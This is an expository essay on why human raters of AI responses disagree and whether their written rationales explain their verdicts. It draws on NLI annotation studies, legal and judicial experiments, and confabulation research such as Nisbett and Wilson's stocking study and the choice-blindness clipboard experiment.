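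In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) then compared these categories with people's own explanations. For their LiveNLI dataset, 48 people labelled 122 pairs of sentences and explained their labels, giving at least ten explanations for each pair. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of the pairs. One of the researchers recoded the pairs by the causes of disagreement found in the explanations. Agreement with the earlier coding was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

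Some of this gap may have come from how the comparison was made. The explanations came from new people, who may have disagreed for different reasons than the original annotators, and the researchers had revised the list of categories. But some causes were hard to see without the explanations. In one pair, the first sentence says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The second says that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some people considered whether his following was large, and others considered whether the stance explained it. Jiang and colleagues added a category for cases like this, in which people answer different questions, and it applied to 28 of the 122 pairs.

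In the invented case, too, one rater may be judging whether the assistant should read the partner's messages, while another takes that for granted and is judging whether it should call him a liar. A researcher could not learn this from the request and response alone.

Six explanations, across three pairs, also showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. All six labels differed from everyone else's, so without the explanations they would have looked like genuine minority views.

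### The same verdict for different reasons

In 16 of the LiveNLI pairs, or about 13 per cent, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people labelled this a contradiction. One argued that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates winter for its dead leaves probably loves summer.

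A later study, *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), introduced the codebook that separates reliance on wording from reliance on knowledge of the world. A coder applied the codebook's eight categories to three explanations for each of 1,002 sentence pairs. In 61.2 per cent of the pairs, explanations of the same label fell into more than one category, a much higher figure than the earlier one.

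The two figures differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The LiTEx codebook has separate categories for meaning and sentence structure, so explanations that make nearly the same point can be put in different categories. Hong and colleagues give an example from another dataset. The first sentence describes something as "highly magnified" and the second calls it "amplified". One annotator wrote that the second sentence paraphrased the first, and another wrote that both suggested it was magnified. The coder put the first explanation under sentence structure and the second under meaning.

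The 61.2 per cent figure also comes from people who were explaining a label they had been given rather than one they had chosen. Their explanations show how many arguments people can make for a label, which may be more than the number that lead people to choose it.

How often people agree for different reasons therefore depends on how finely the codebook divides reasons. A developer can avoid much of this problem by counting two reasons as different only if they would require different fixes. "He never agreed to this" and "his texts are private" would then count as the same objection, but "she searched his phone" would count as a different one.

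### Different verdicts for similar reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label. Hong and colleagues used this dataset and four annotators from LiveNLI to find out whether people who disagree about labels also give different kinds of reasons. Four annotators can be paired in six ways. For each item, the researchers calculated the share of pairings in which both explanations belonged to the same category:

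| How the four labels divided | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, 24 per cent of pairs in VariErr and 38 per cent in LiveNLI gave different kinds of reasons. In LiveNLI, that share hardly changed as disagreement over the label grew, so the kinds of reasons annotators gave were a poor guide to whether they would disagree on the label.

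The lower rows include pairings of annotators on the same side, so they imply only a minimum for how often opponents gave the same kind of reason. In a two-against-two split, two of the six pairings are allies and four are opponents. VariErr's average of 0.56 means that about 3.36 of the six pairings matched. Even if both pairs of allies always matched, about 1.36 of the four pairs of opponents, or 34 per cent, must have matched too. The same calculation gives a minimum of 40 per cent for LiveNLI.

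In one LiveNLI example, two annotators gave the same reason for different labels. The first sentence describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the second describes the hunches as unrealistic. Both annotators pointed out that the first sentence doesn't specify whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neutral" and the other chose "contradiction". Clearer instructions about how to label missing information might have resolved the disagreement.

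In the case of the partner's messages, two raters might likewise both write that nobody knows how the user got them. One objects for that reason, while the other thinks the assistant should assume the best. Their codes would be identical unless the coder also recorded what each rater concluded from the point.

Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more reliably than annotators who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. They infer that reasoning varies more than labels do, but the result may also partly reflect the categories, some of which nearly imply a label. For example, annotators who explain that the text does not mention something usually choose "neutral". The original LiTEx coder also saw the label while coding each explanation. If the coder for these datasets did too, that may have strengthened the link between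 category and label.

VariErr's design goes beyond comparing categories. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), its annotators returned two months later and judged the pooled labels and explanations under blinded conditions. Weber-Genzel and colleagues could then treat a label as an error because its reason was invalid, not merely because few people had chosen it. A developer could similarly show approvers the objectors' rationales, to distinguish approvers who find an objection sound but outweighed from those who think it gets the facts wrong.

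### Personal styles of explanation

Some differences between explanations come from the person writing them rather than the item being explained. Hong and colleagues compared four LiveNLI annotators on the same 115 items. One relied on general knowledge of how the world works in 54 per cent of her explanations, while the others did so in 16 to 26 per cent.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (May 2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues tested whether such habits are stable enough to identify people. They trained classifiers on the four VariErr annotators' work on 250 items and tested them on the other 250. From a single explanation, a classifier that used only surface features, such as length, negation and words like "might", identified the annotator about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

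The researchers then converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the part that reflected the sentences under discussion. From what remained, they could identify the annotator 57.3 per cent of the time using one explanation and 96.4 per cent of the time using the average of 50. Averaging works because the subject matter changes from item to item while a person's habits recur. The numbers also reflected which labels each annotator tended to choose, so the 96.4 per cent doesn't measure writing style alone. The study had only four annotators, so it also provides little evidence of how easily one could pick a person out of a large pool.

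A coder could easily mistake such habits for differences in what raters think. Suppose some raters hedge with "might" or "could" in 60 per cent of their rationales, whatever the subject, and the rest do so in 20 per cent. If six of the eight objectors and three of the twelve approvers are habitual hedgers, about half of the objections and 30 per cent of the approvals will contain a hedge. A coder who reads hedges as doubt about the facts will report that the objectors are less certain of what would happen, even though the difference comes entirely from how these people write.

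Annotators' writing style can also be related to the labels they choose. The VariErr annotator who used modal words such as "might" most often also chose "neutral" most often. She may have been a cautious writer, or explaining a "neutral" label may require cautious words.

A developer can check for this by having the same raters judge many cases and comparing each rationale with the rater's usual way of writing. If a rater hedges everywhere, a hedge in one case means little. But discounting every habit would be a mistake. A rater who repeatedly brings up privacy may do so because she cares about it, and the developer is looking for lasting differences in values like this one.

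### Two lawyers and forty cases

Even experts can disagree on reasons. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists predicted the outcome for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said the state had violated, and highlighted the facts that influenced their prediction. Across 76 combinations of case and article, their agreement on which words to highlight had an average kappa of only 0.24.

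Xu and colleagues classified possible causes of disagreement and tested several of them using measurable proxies. Agreement was lower for allegations that the court's public database omitted, usually because they were secondary to the main one (0.086, compared with 0.278 for the rest). It was also lower for the right to a fair trial (0.150, compared with 0.260), because that article has many parts and the lawyers did not know which one was at issue. The researchers conclude that missing information about the allegations was the main problem, and the lawyers' comments support this. But fair-trial cases may be harder for other reasons, and the researchers did not repeat the exercise with fuller information.

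The lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts in cases where the judges had split than in cases where the judges were unanimous (0.344, compared with 0.218). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had settled since those judgments. Another possibility is that lawyers can agree about which facts matter while disagreeing about their legal effect. The highlights can't show which explanation is right, because they record the text a lawyer marked but not what she concluded from it. The study's most relevant result is also unclear. Xu and colleagues report that the lawyers' highlights agreed more when they predicted different outcomes, but their description of how they coded the predictions implies the opposite.

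### How far do these findings apply to AI responses?

No known study has coded raters' reasons to sort their disagreements over AI responses into ambiguity, facts and values. We therefore have to rely on the studies of language and law, and some of their findings should apply better than others. People can agree for different reasons and disagree for similar ones even when comparing two short sentences, so they probably do so at least sometimes when judging a couple's private messages. The lawyers disagreed because of missing context, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more when a prompt lacked context.

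The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Annotators who compare two sentences have most of the information they need and seldom care which label is chosen. Raters of a hard case have to imagine the people involved, and they may want to appear fair or kind. They may also differ only in how they weigh the same considerations, which cannot be recorded with a codebook that has no codes for values.

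In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Agreement was poor on every scale and worst on the one for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 on that scale, while another spread her scores over 3, 4 and 5.

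Interviews helped explain the gap. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about values that better measurement could not resolve, but their evidence suggests that the psychiatrists also differed over definitions and facts. They defined an adequate boundary differently, and a rule on whether a reminder was necessary might have brought their scores closer together. The stricter one also relied on a factual claim, that an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or whom else the user might consult. They could still have disagreed about the proper role of AI after settling both points, but the researchers did not test this. Because the interviews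 took place after all the ratings, they explain each psychiatrist's general approach better than any particular score.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate sources of disagreement like those discussed here without asking people for reasons. They argue that written reasons cost too much to collect, are hard to compare and may not reflect how people decided. Instead, they had a program learn simple rules that reproduce each person's labels. They applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged whether the AI's responses in 350 conversations were safe, and compared each person's rules with rules learned from experts' labels.

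Some raters labelled conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge only the AI. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, and the researchers attribute these objections to an ambiguous policy. They treat systematic differences between demographic groups as differences in values.

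Labels alone are weak evidence for these distinctions. A rater who objects to changing the subject may have found the policy unclear, or may have understood it and thought it too lax, and would give the same label either way. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate. Their scheme also has no category for beliefs about facts. In one conversation, the AI seemed to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. The researchers treat this as a difference in perspective, but the college-educated raters may just have thought the cough was more likely to be something serious. A sentence from each rater explaining the label would have given some evidence of which it was.

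## Does having to give a reason change the verdict?

Asking raters to write a reason could change the verdicts the reasons are meant to explain. In the invented case, a rater who expects to write a reason may object to the response because "it invades his privacy" is easier to put into words than her sense that the user needs help. Or she may choose the verdict she thinks the developer will accept. Either effect would make her verdict a worse guide to what she believes. But she may also think for longer and notice something she would have missed, which would often improve her verdict.

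### Jams and college courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts less than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

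Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises did harm in different ways. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, perhaps because a jam's lumps are easier to describe than its flavour. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

Agreement with experts is a debatable standard, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't wrong about her own taste. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed by analysing reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. But they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences on their own, and that analysis can lead them away from those preferences when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. The follow-up comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication.

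### Writing for a reader

Someone usually reads a rater's reason, so asking for one adds what psychologists call accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others. It is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgment, not just which side they took.

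*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises earlier work by Tetlock, which found that people tend to move towards their audience's view when they know it. They may also spend more effort rationalising decisions they have already made. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Do the Right Thing* put advertising professionals in a simulated meeting and found that accountability could lead them to stress information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information.

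Raters of AI responses can often guess what their audience thinks. If the developer's instructions include a principle about protecting people outside the conversation, objecting looks like the approved answer. Pay can add to the pressure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of how features such as length and jargon influence preferences between AI responses, warned its raters that it could not accept submissions without enough detail or care. A rater worried about her pay has a reason to prefer the response that gives her more to write about, and length and structure are easy to write about. All four studies with this warning used the same settings, so they cannot show whether it affected anyone's choice.

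### Copying a passage from the page

The best evidence that a rationale requirement can help comes from judging search results. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers gave only a verdict in one version of the task, while in the other they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages and compared them with existing expert judgments.

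| | Verdict only | Verdict and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

McDonnell and colleagues ignored the excerpts when calculating these figures, so the improvement came from requiring an excerpt, not from using it to remove bad answers. The small increase in time applies only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8 per cent of the workforce but did about half of the judging. They too were slower at first. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, marking supporting passages doubled the time annotators needed.

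Much of the gain may have come from discouraging guesswork. The experts considered 54 per cent of the pages relevant, so a worker could have scored 54 per cent by calling every page relevant. If half the workers guessed at random and the rest were right 80 per cent of the time, their average would be 65 per cent, the same as the accuracy measured without excerpts. Requiring excerpts could have made guessers read the page or driven them away. Both versions of the task paid the same, and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, point out that workers may try a task and abandon it if the pay seems too low for the effort.

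Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the excerpt version had attracted more experienced workers. Some of the data had since been lost, but in the 43 per cent that remained, the proportion of experienced workers was similar in both versions. Accuracy was higher with excerpts than without for both inexperienced workers (74.7 per cent against 61.5) and experienced ones (78.5 against 63). Careful people in both groups may still have been more willing to stay.

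Free-text reasons have a weaker record than copied excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues in which asking for written justifications did not by itself make labels more accurate. They also cite Drapeau and colleagues, who had workers justify an answer and then reconsider it after seeing an opposing argument. This improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers improved it more. Copying an excerpt forces a worker to look at the page, and a program can check that the excerpt appears there. But a rater in the invented case could not copy "he isn't here to give his side" from the conversation.

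Hard cases also have no expert answers to check a rise in agreement against. If requiring a rationale changed the twelve-to-eight split to sixteen to four, the four raters who switched might have read the case more carefully, or they might have dropped a view they found hard to defend.

Agreement can also rise because raters see each other's work. McDonnell and colleagues had reviewers see a first worker's verdict and excerpt before giving their own verdict. Reviewers corrected 82 per cent of the first workers' errors, and their kappa was 0.85. But the four reviewers of each page had all seen the same first verdict, which could have raised their agreement. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading reasons written by a language model sways people's judgments of what is plausible. A developer studying disagreement between raters should therefore collect their verdicts before showing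 them anyone else's reasons.

### Judges who wrote first

Judges' decisions resemble hard cases more than web searches do. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income in full, but sympathy for the motorcyclist was a reason to reduce the sum. All the judges wrote reasons, some before deciding and some afterwards. Of the 37 judges who wrote first, 24 (65 per cent) supported full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first (32 per cent).

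Liu concludes that writing their reasons first made the judges more deliberate and less emotional. It may also have drawn them towards the outcome that was easiest to justify, since a judge can cite a rule for full payment but may struggle to say how much to reduce it because a wife was in labour. If writing first also moves raters towards the written rule, fewer of them will report that the rule is wrong, which is a problem for a developer who wants to find out where a behavioural principle gives bad results.

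A second experiment tested whether writing reduces the influence of something that judges should ignore. Three men robbed a woman, who chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had used excessive force in self-defence. Some also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which was irrelevant to the charge. Liu assigned 145 judges at random to read about the bribe or not, and to decide directly, write reasons first, or wait at least a minute before deciding. The average sentences, in years, were:

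| Procedure | No bribe mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Waiting reduced the gap as much as writing did, so the benefit may have come from extra thought. The evidence is not strong, because the reduction from writing was significant only at the 10 per cent level and the reduction from waiting narrowly missed that level. Conviction rates did not differ significantly under any procedure.

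In a separate theft case, some judges read that the defendant had a previous conviction, which the law requires them to consider. This added about a year to the average sentence, whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. That is some evidence that writing reasons did not simply make judges pay less attention to everything.

Written reasons can also make a biased decision look justified. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by irrelevant factors. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that delegating the writing, as judges do when clerks draft their opinions, reinforced biases. A rater who has a chatbot write her reason may lose any benefit of writing it herself.

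Liu does not think the jam studies are evidence against having judges write reasons, because the studies concern taste and judging is mainly analytical. Rating AI responses involves both taste and analysis. Choosing between a warm answer and a brisk one resembles choosing a jam, while deciding whether the partner's privacy outweighs the user's interests is more like deciding a legal case. Requiring reasons could therefore help in some cases and do harm in others within the same project.

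### Before the verdict, after it, or only from some raters

Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but reasons written afterwards are less likely to help. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests, among other remedies for unstable preferences, having raters state their criteria before they choose, though its experiments do not test this. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of jury verdicts, argues that jurors who already favour one side may give reasons that share the biases of their verdict and make them more confident in it.

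Asking for a reason after the verdict protects the verdict, provided the rater doesn't expect the request. Once she has explained one case, she will expect to explain the next. One solution is to ask each rater for a reason only on her last case, after locking the verdict, and to vary which case comes last. This gives only one reason per rater, but it explains a verdict she reached without expecting to justify it. Liu's judges who decided before writing their reasons were more confident than those who wrote first (69 per cent against 56), so raters may defend a locked verdict more firmly than they held it when they decided.

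Asking for explanations on only a random subset of cases saves money, but if raters know that any verdict might need a reason, they may judge every case with a reader in mind. To avoid this, the developer can instead choose raters at random, ask only them for reasons, and never mention reasons to the rest.

### A group that gives no reasons

Suppose a developer has 400 fresh raters judge the invented case, randomly assigning half to give only a verdict and half to write a reason first. If 120 of the first group approve (60 per cent) and 96 of the second (48 per cent), requiring a reason lowers approval by an estimated 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 22. With the same percentages but only ten raters in each group, the margin of error would be about 43 points either way, which is too wide to be useful.

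In this example, raters who give reasons vote 48 to 52 and raters who give none vote 60 to 40, so the coded rationales would explain only the first vote. If the developer wants to know how people react to the assistant in ordinary use, the verdicts without reasons are probably the better guide. She may prefer verdicts that raters have had to think through if she is drafting a principle she will have to defend.

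Dropouts can make the groups' approval rates differ even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 120 of 200 raters in the writing group would approve, but 40 of those 120 quit because they dislike writing. The approval rate would fall from 60 per cent to 50 per cent, or 80 of the remaining 160. The developer should report how many raters left each group and, if possible, collect a verdict without a reason from those who refuse to write.

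Asking the same people twice, first without reasons and then with them, is not enough to show that giving reasons changed their verdicts, because people may change their minds on a second judgment anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If a third of verdicts changed after a developer began asking for reasons, most of that change might have happened without the request. To measure the effect of giving reasons, the developer would need another group that judged twice without giving any.

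A comparison should change one thing at a time. In the second experiment in *Diverging Decisions?*, 292 mock jurors deliberated in groups about a defamation case. Those who used an ordinary verdict form found for the plaintiff more often than those whose form asked factual questions and required reasons. Either addition could have produced the difference. The first experiment, with 267 people, found a similar difference for a form that asked factual questions without requiring reasons, so the questions may have caused the difference in the second experiment.

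Four groups would let a developer separate the effects of thinking, writing and having a reader:

| Group | What it adds to the group above |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | |
| Wait, then verdict | Time to think |
| Write private notes, then verdict | Putting reasons into words |
| Write reasons for the developer, then verdict | A reader |

The wait should last about as long as writing takes, or the third group will also have more time to think. Its raters must believe that nobody will read their notes.

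No known study has randomly assigned whether raters of AI responses give reasons and then compared their verdicts. Some datasets, such as Meta's Community Alignment, contain choices both with and without reasons, but comparing them would measure the effect of giving a reason only if the explained choices were a random subset. If raters explained the choices they found easiest to defend, the two groups would differ even if giving a reason had no effect.

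## Do people know why they judged as they did?

Even when asking raters for a reason doesn't change their verdict, the reason they give may not be what produced it. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere but false explanation of one's own judgment or action. They detect it by changing a factor that affects people's judgments, asking those people for their reasons, and checking whether they mention that factor.

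### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind those judgments. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause from theories they share with the rest of their culture, though this may feel like looking inward. Their answer can be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit.

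In what seemed to be a consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

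The stocking study is an unusual test because the four pairs were identical, so shoppers asked to name the best had to imagine a difference, whereas a rater in a hard case has real considerations to weigh. The effect of position was also found in the group as a whole. Nobody can tell which shoppers would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order, so some of those who denied that position influenced them may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that others may have denied it because they did not want to look foolish.

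Their other experiments are closer to what raters do. In one, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other, and students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating. A rater who dislikes a response's lecturing tone might likewise come to think the response is less accurate, and then give inaccuracy as her reason.

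People also attribute their judgements to things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. A rater could give the most striking detail of a request as her reason, even though she would have reached the same verdict without it.

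### Could an outsider have guessed?

If people explain themselves with shared theories, an outsider who knows the theories should be able to predict the explanations. Nisbett and Wilson describe a test of this by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Different versions of the file varied five factors, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how the same factors would affect them. The correlations were:

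| Quality rated | Readers' reports with the real effects | Readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. NVIDIA instructed its raters, in written guidelines, to give a lot of weight to correctness. A rater who wrote that she chose the more correct response may have been right, but anyone who had read the guidelines could have predicted her answer, so by this standard it is not evidence of introspection.

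The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares group averages across only five factors. With five points, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.86 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.11. Critics who reanalysed the study found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the reasons for their judgments accurately when an influence is easy to notice, is a plausible cause of the judgment and has few plausible alternatives. They expect errors about the effects of position, order and contrast with whatever came before. In a rating session, these would include the effects of which response appeared first and how shocking the previous case was. They also expect people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen, so a rater put off by the lack of a warning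 might blame something the response did contain.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would defend moral opinions that they had not expressed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism.

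The survey was attached to a clipboard. On its first page, a lightly glued slip of paper carried some of the statements and hid another version of them underneath. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When she turned back to the page, she saw her own ratings beside the previously hidden statements, some of which had the opposite meaning. For example, "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted" in a statement about surveillance. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

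Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent accepted at least one. An answer counted as corrected even if the participant said only afterwards, in an interview with increasingly specific questions, that something had seemed wrong. Three judges who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous assessment, 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

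The experiment shows that people can coherently justify an answer they never gave, so a fluent rationale may be inaccurate. It is weaker evidence about the reasons people give for their real answers. Someone who favours surveillance may already have thought about privacy and decided that security mattered more. If the clipboard shows that she opposes surveillance, she can cite privacy without inventing anything, though she is wrong to think it decided her answer.

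Hall and colleagues also point out a problem for the theory that people base moral judgments on gut feelings and make up the arguments later. If the participants had strong feelings about these statements, the reversed versions should have felt wrong.

If a rater clicks the wrong button, or the software swaps two responses before asking for a reason, the rater may defend the recorded verdict instead of correcting it. A coder could not detect the error from the rationale. The developer could catch some of these errors by hiding the recorded verdict and asking raters to restate their own verdict in words before explaining it.

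A rater's confidence would be little protection against confabulated rationales. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) reports that people can confabulate confidently when only weak internal evidence supports their decision. This may apply to raters who could easily have judged a hard case the other way.

### Which moral principles can people state?

Researchers can check a stated reason more directly if they already know what influenced the judgment. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) identified that influence by comparing judgments of paired dilemmas that differed in one respect.

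In one dilemma, Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which would slow it and save five people. The other three dilemmas each change one thing:

- Jeff can let the man fall by not pulling a lever that would prevent it. Comparing him with Evan tests whether people think harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions.
- Frank can push the man off the bridge himself, which tests whether physical contact makes the harm worse.
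- Dennis can divert the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, but pulling the lever also drops a man in front of it there. He foresees the man's death without needing it, whereas Evan uses the man to stop the boxcar. This tests whether people think harm is worse as a means than as a side effect.

Cushman and colleagues used 18 such pairs, six for each principle. They analysed ratings from 332 online volunteers, who judged each act or omission on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Average ratings differed in the expected direction for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. All three principles therefore influenced the group's judgments.

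The volunteers then explained their ratings of up to five pairs. They saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which they had judged more permissible. The researchers asked only about pairs on which a volunteer's ratings had followed the principle. They received 591 explanations, discarded 65 that were nonsensical or showed a misunderstanding, and coded the other 526 for five attributes. An explanation could have more than one attribute.

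| Attribute of the explanation | Action or omission | Physical contact | Means or side effect | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: names a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Failed: offers a principle that does not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Uncertain: says that the writer is unsure how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% | 0.78 |
| Denial: says that there is no moral difference after all | 2% | 13% | 17% | 0.67 |
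| Alternative: adds facts to the story or claims a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% | 0.69 |

The two coders agreed on 89 per cent of the failed explanations, but the kappa was only 0.32, so the figures for these explanations are unreliable. The coders agreed much better on the other attributes. An explanation could count as sufficient without naming the principle under test, but 95 per cent of the sufficient ones relied on it.

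Most people could say that causing harm seemed worse to them than allowing it. Far fewer could say that harming someone as a means seemed worse than harming them as a side effect, although their ratings followed that distinction too. Physical contact fell in between. People often recognised that it had affected their judgments but did not want to defend it. One volunteer admitted to being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

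Chance may account for some of the trouble volunteers had explaining their judgments about means and side effects. In five of those six pairs, the average ratings differed by half a point or less on the seven-point scale. Some volunteers may have rated the two stories differently for no particular reason, in which case they had nothing to explain. Cushman and colleagues checked whether the size of the rating difference could explain their results, and the three principles still differed on every attribute. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but 18 pairs are too few to rule it out.

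The high figure for actions and omissions may also overstate how many volunteers consciously used the principle when judging. They had both stories in front of them when they wrote their explanations, so they could have worked out the principle only then. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at showing that people did not reason consciously from a principle than at showing that they did.

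In the invented case, a rater might object to an assistant that searches the partner's messages for lies, but not to one that notices a lie while translating them for the user. The distinction between means and side effect could explain her verdicts without appearing in her rationale. If other raters on both sides could not state the distinction either, the codes would not include it, and a developer might write a principle that leaves it out.

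### Facts that are not in the story

The last row of the table matters most to a developer who uses rationales to find unclear cases. It combines two kinds of explanation that Cushman and colleagues do not report separately. Some volunteers relied on facts that were not in the story, and a few assumed that a harm would not happen when the text said it would. Others said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button.

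Some of these volunteers may have been telling the truth, since people do misread stories and click the wrong button. But honest mistakes should be about equally common whichever principle a pair tests, because the researchers built all the stories in the same way and used some, like Evan's, in more than one kind of pair. Volunteers gave alternative explanations for 9 per cent of all the pairs they judged about contact, 9 per cent of those about means and side effects, and only 5 per cent of those about actions and omissions (p = 0.006). The researchers conclude that some volunteers could not justify their ratings and made up an explanation when asked for one.

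The comparison is between principles, not people, so it cannot identify which explanations were made up. Being unable to find a reason also doesn't fully account for the pattern, because people gave sufficient explanations almost twice as often for the contact principle as for the one about means and side effects, but gave alternative explanations about equally often for both. Perhaps people also look for another explanation when they know the real one and are reluctant to endorse it.

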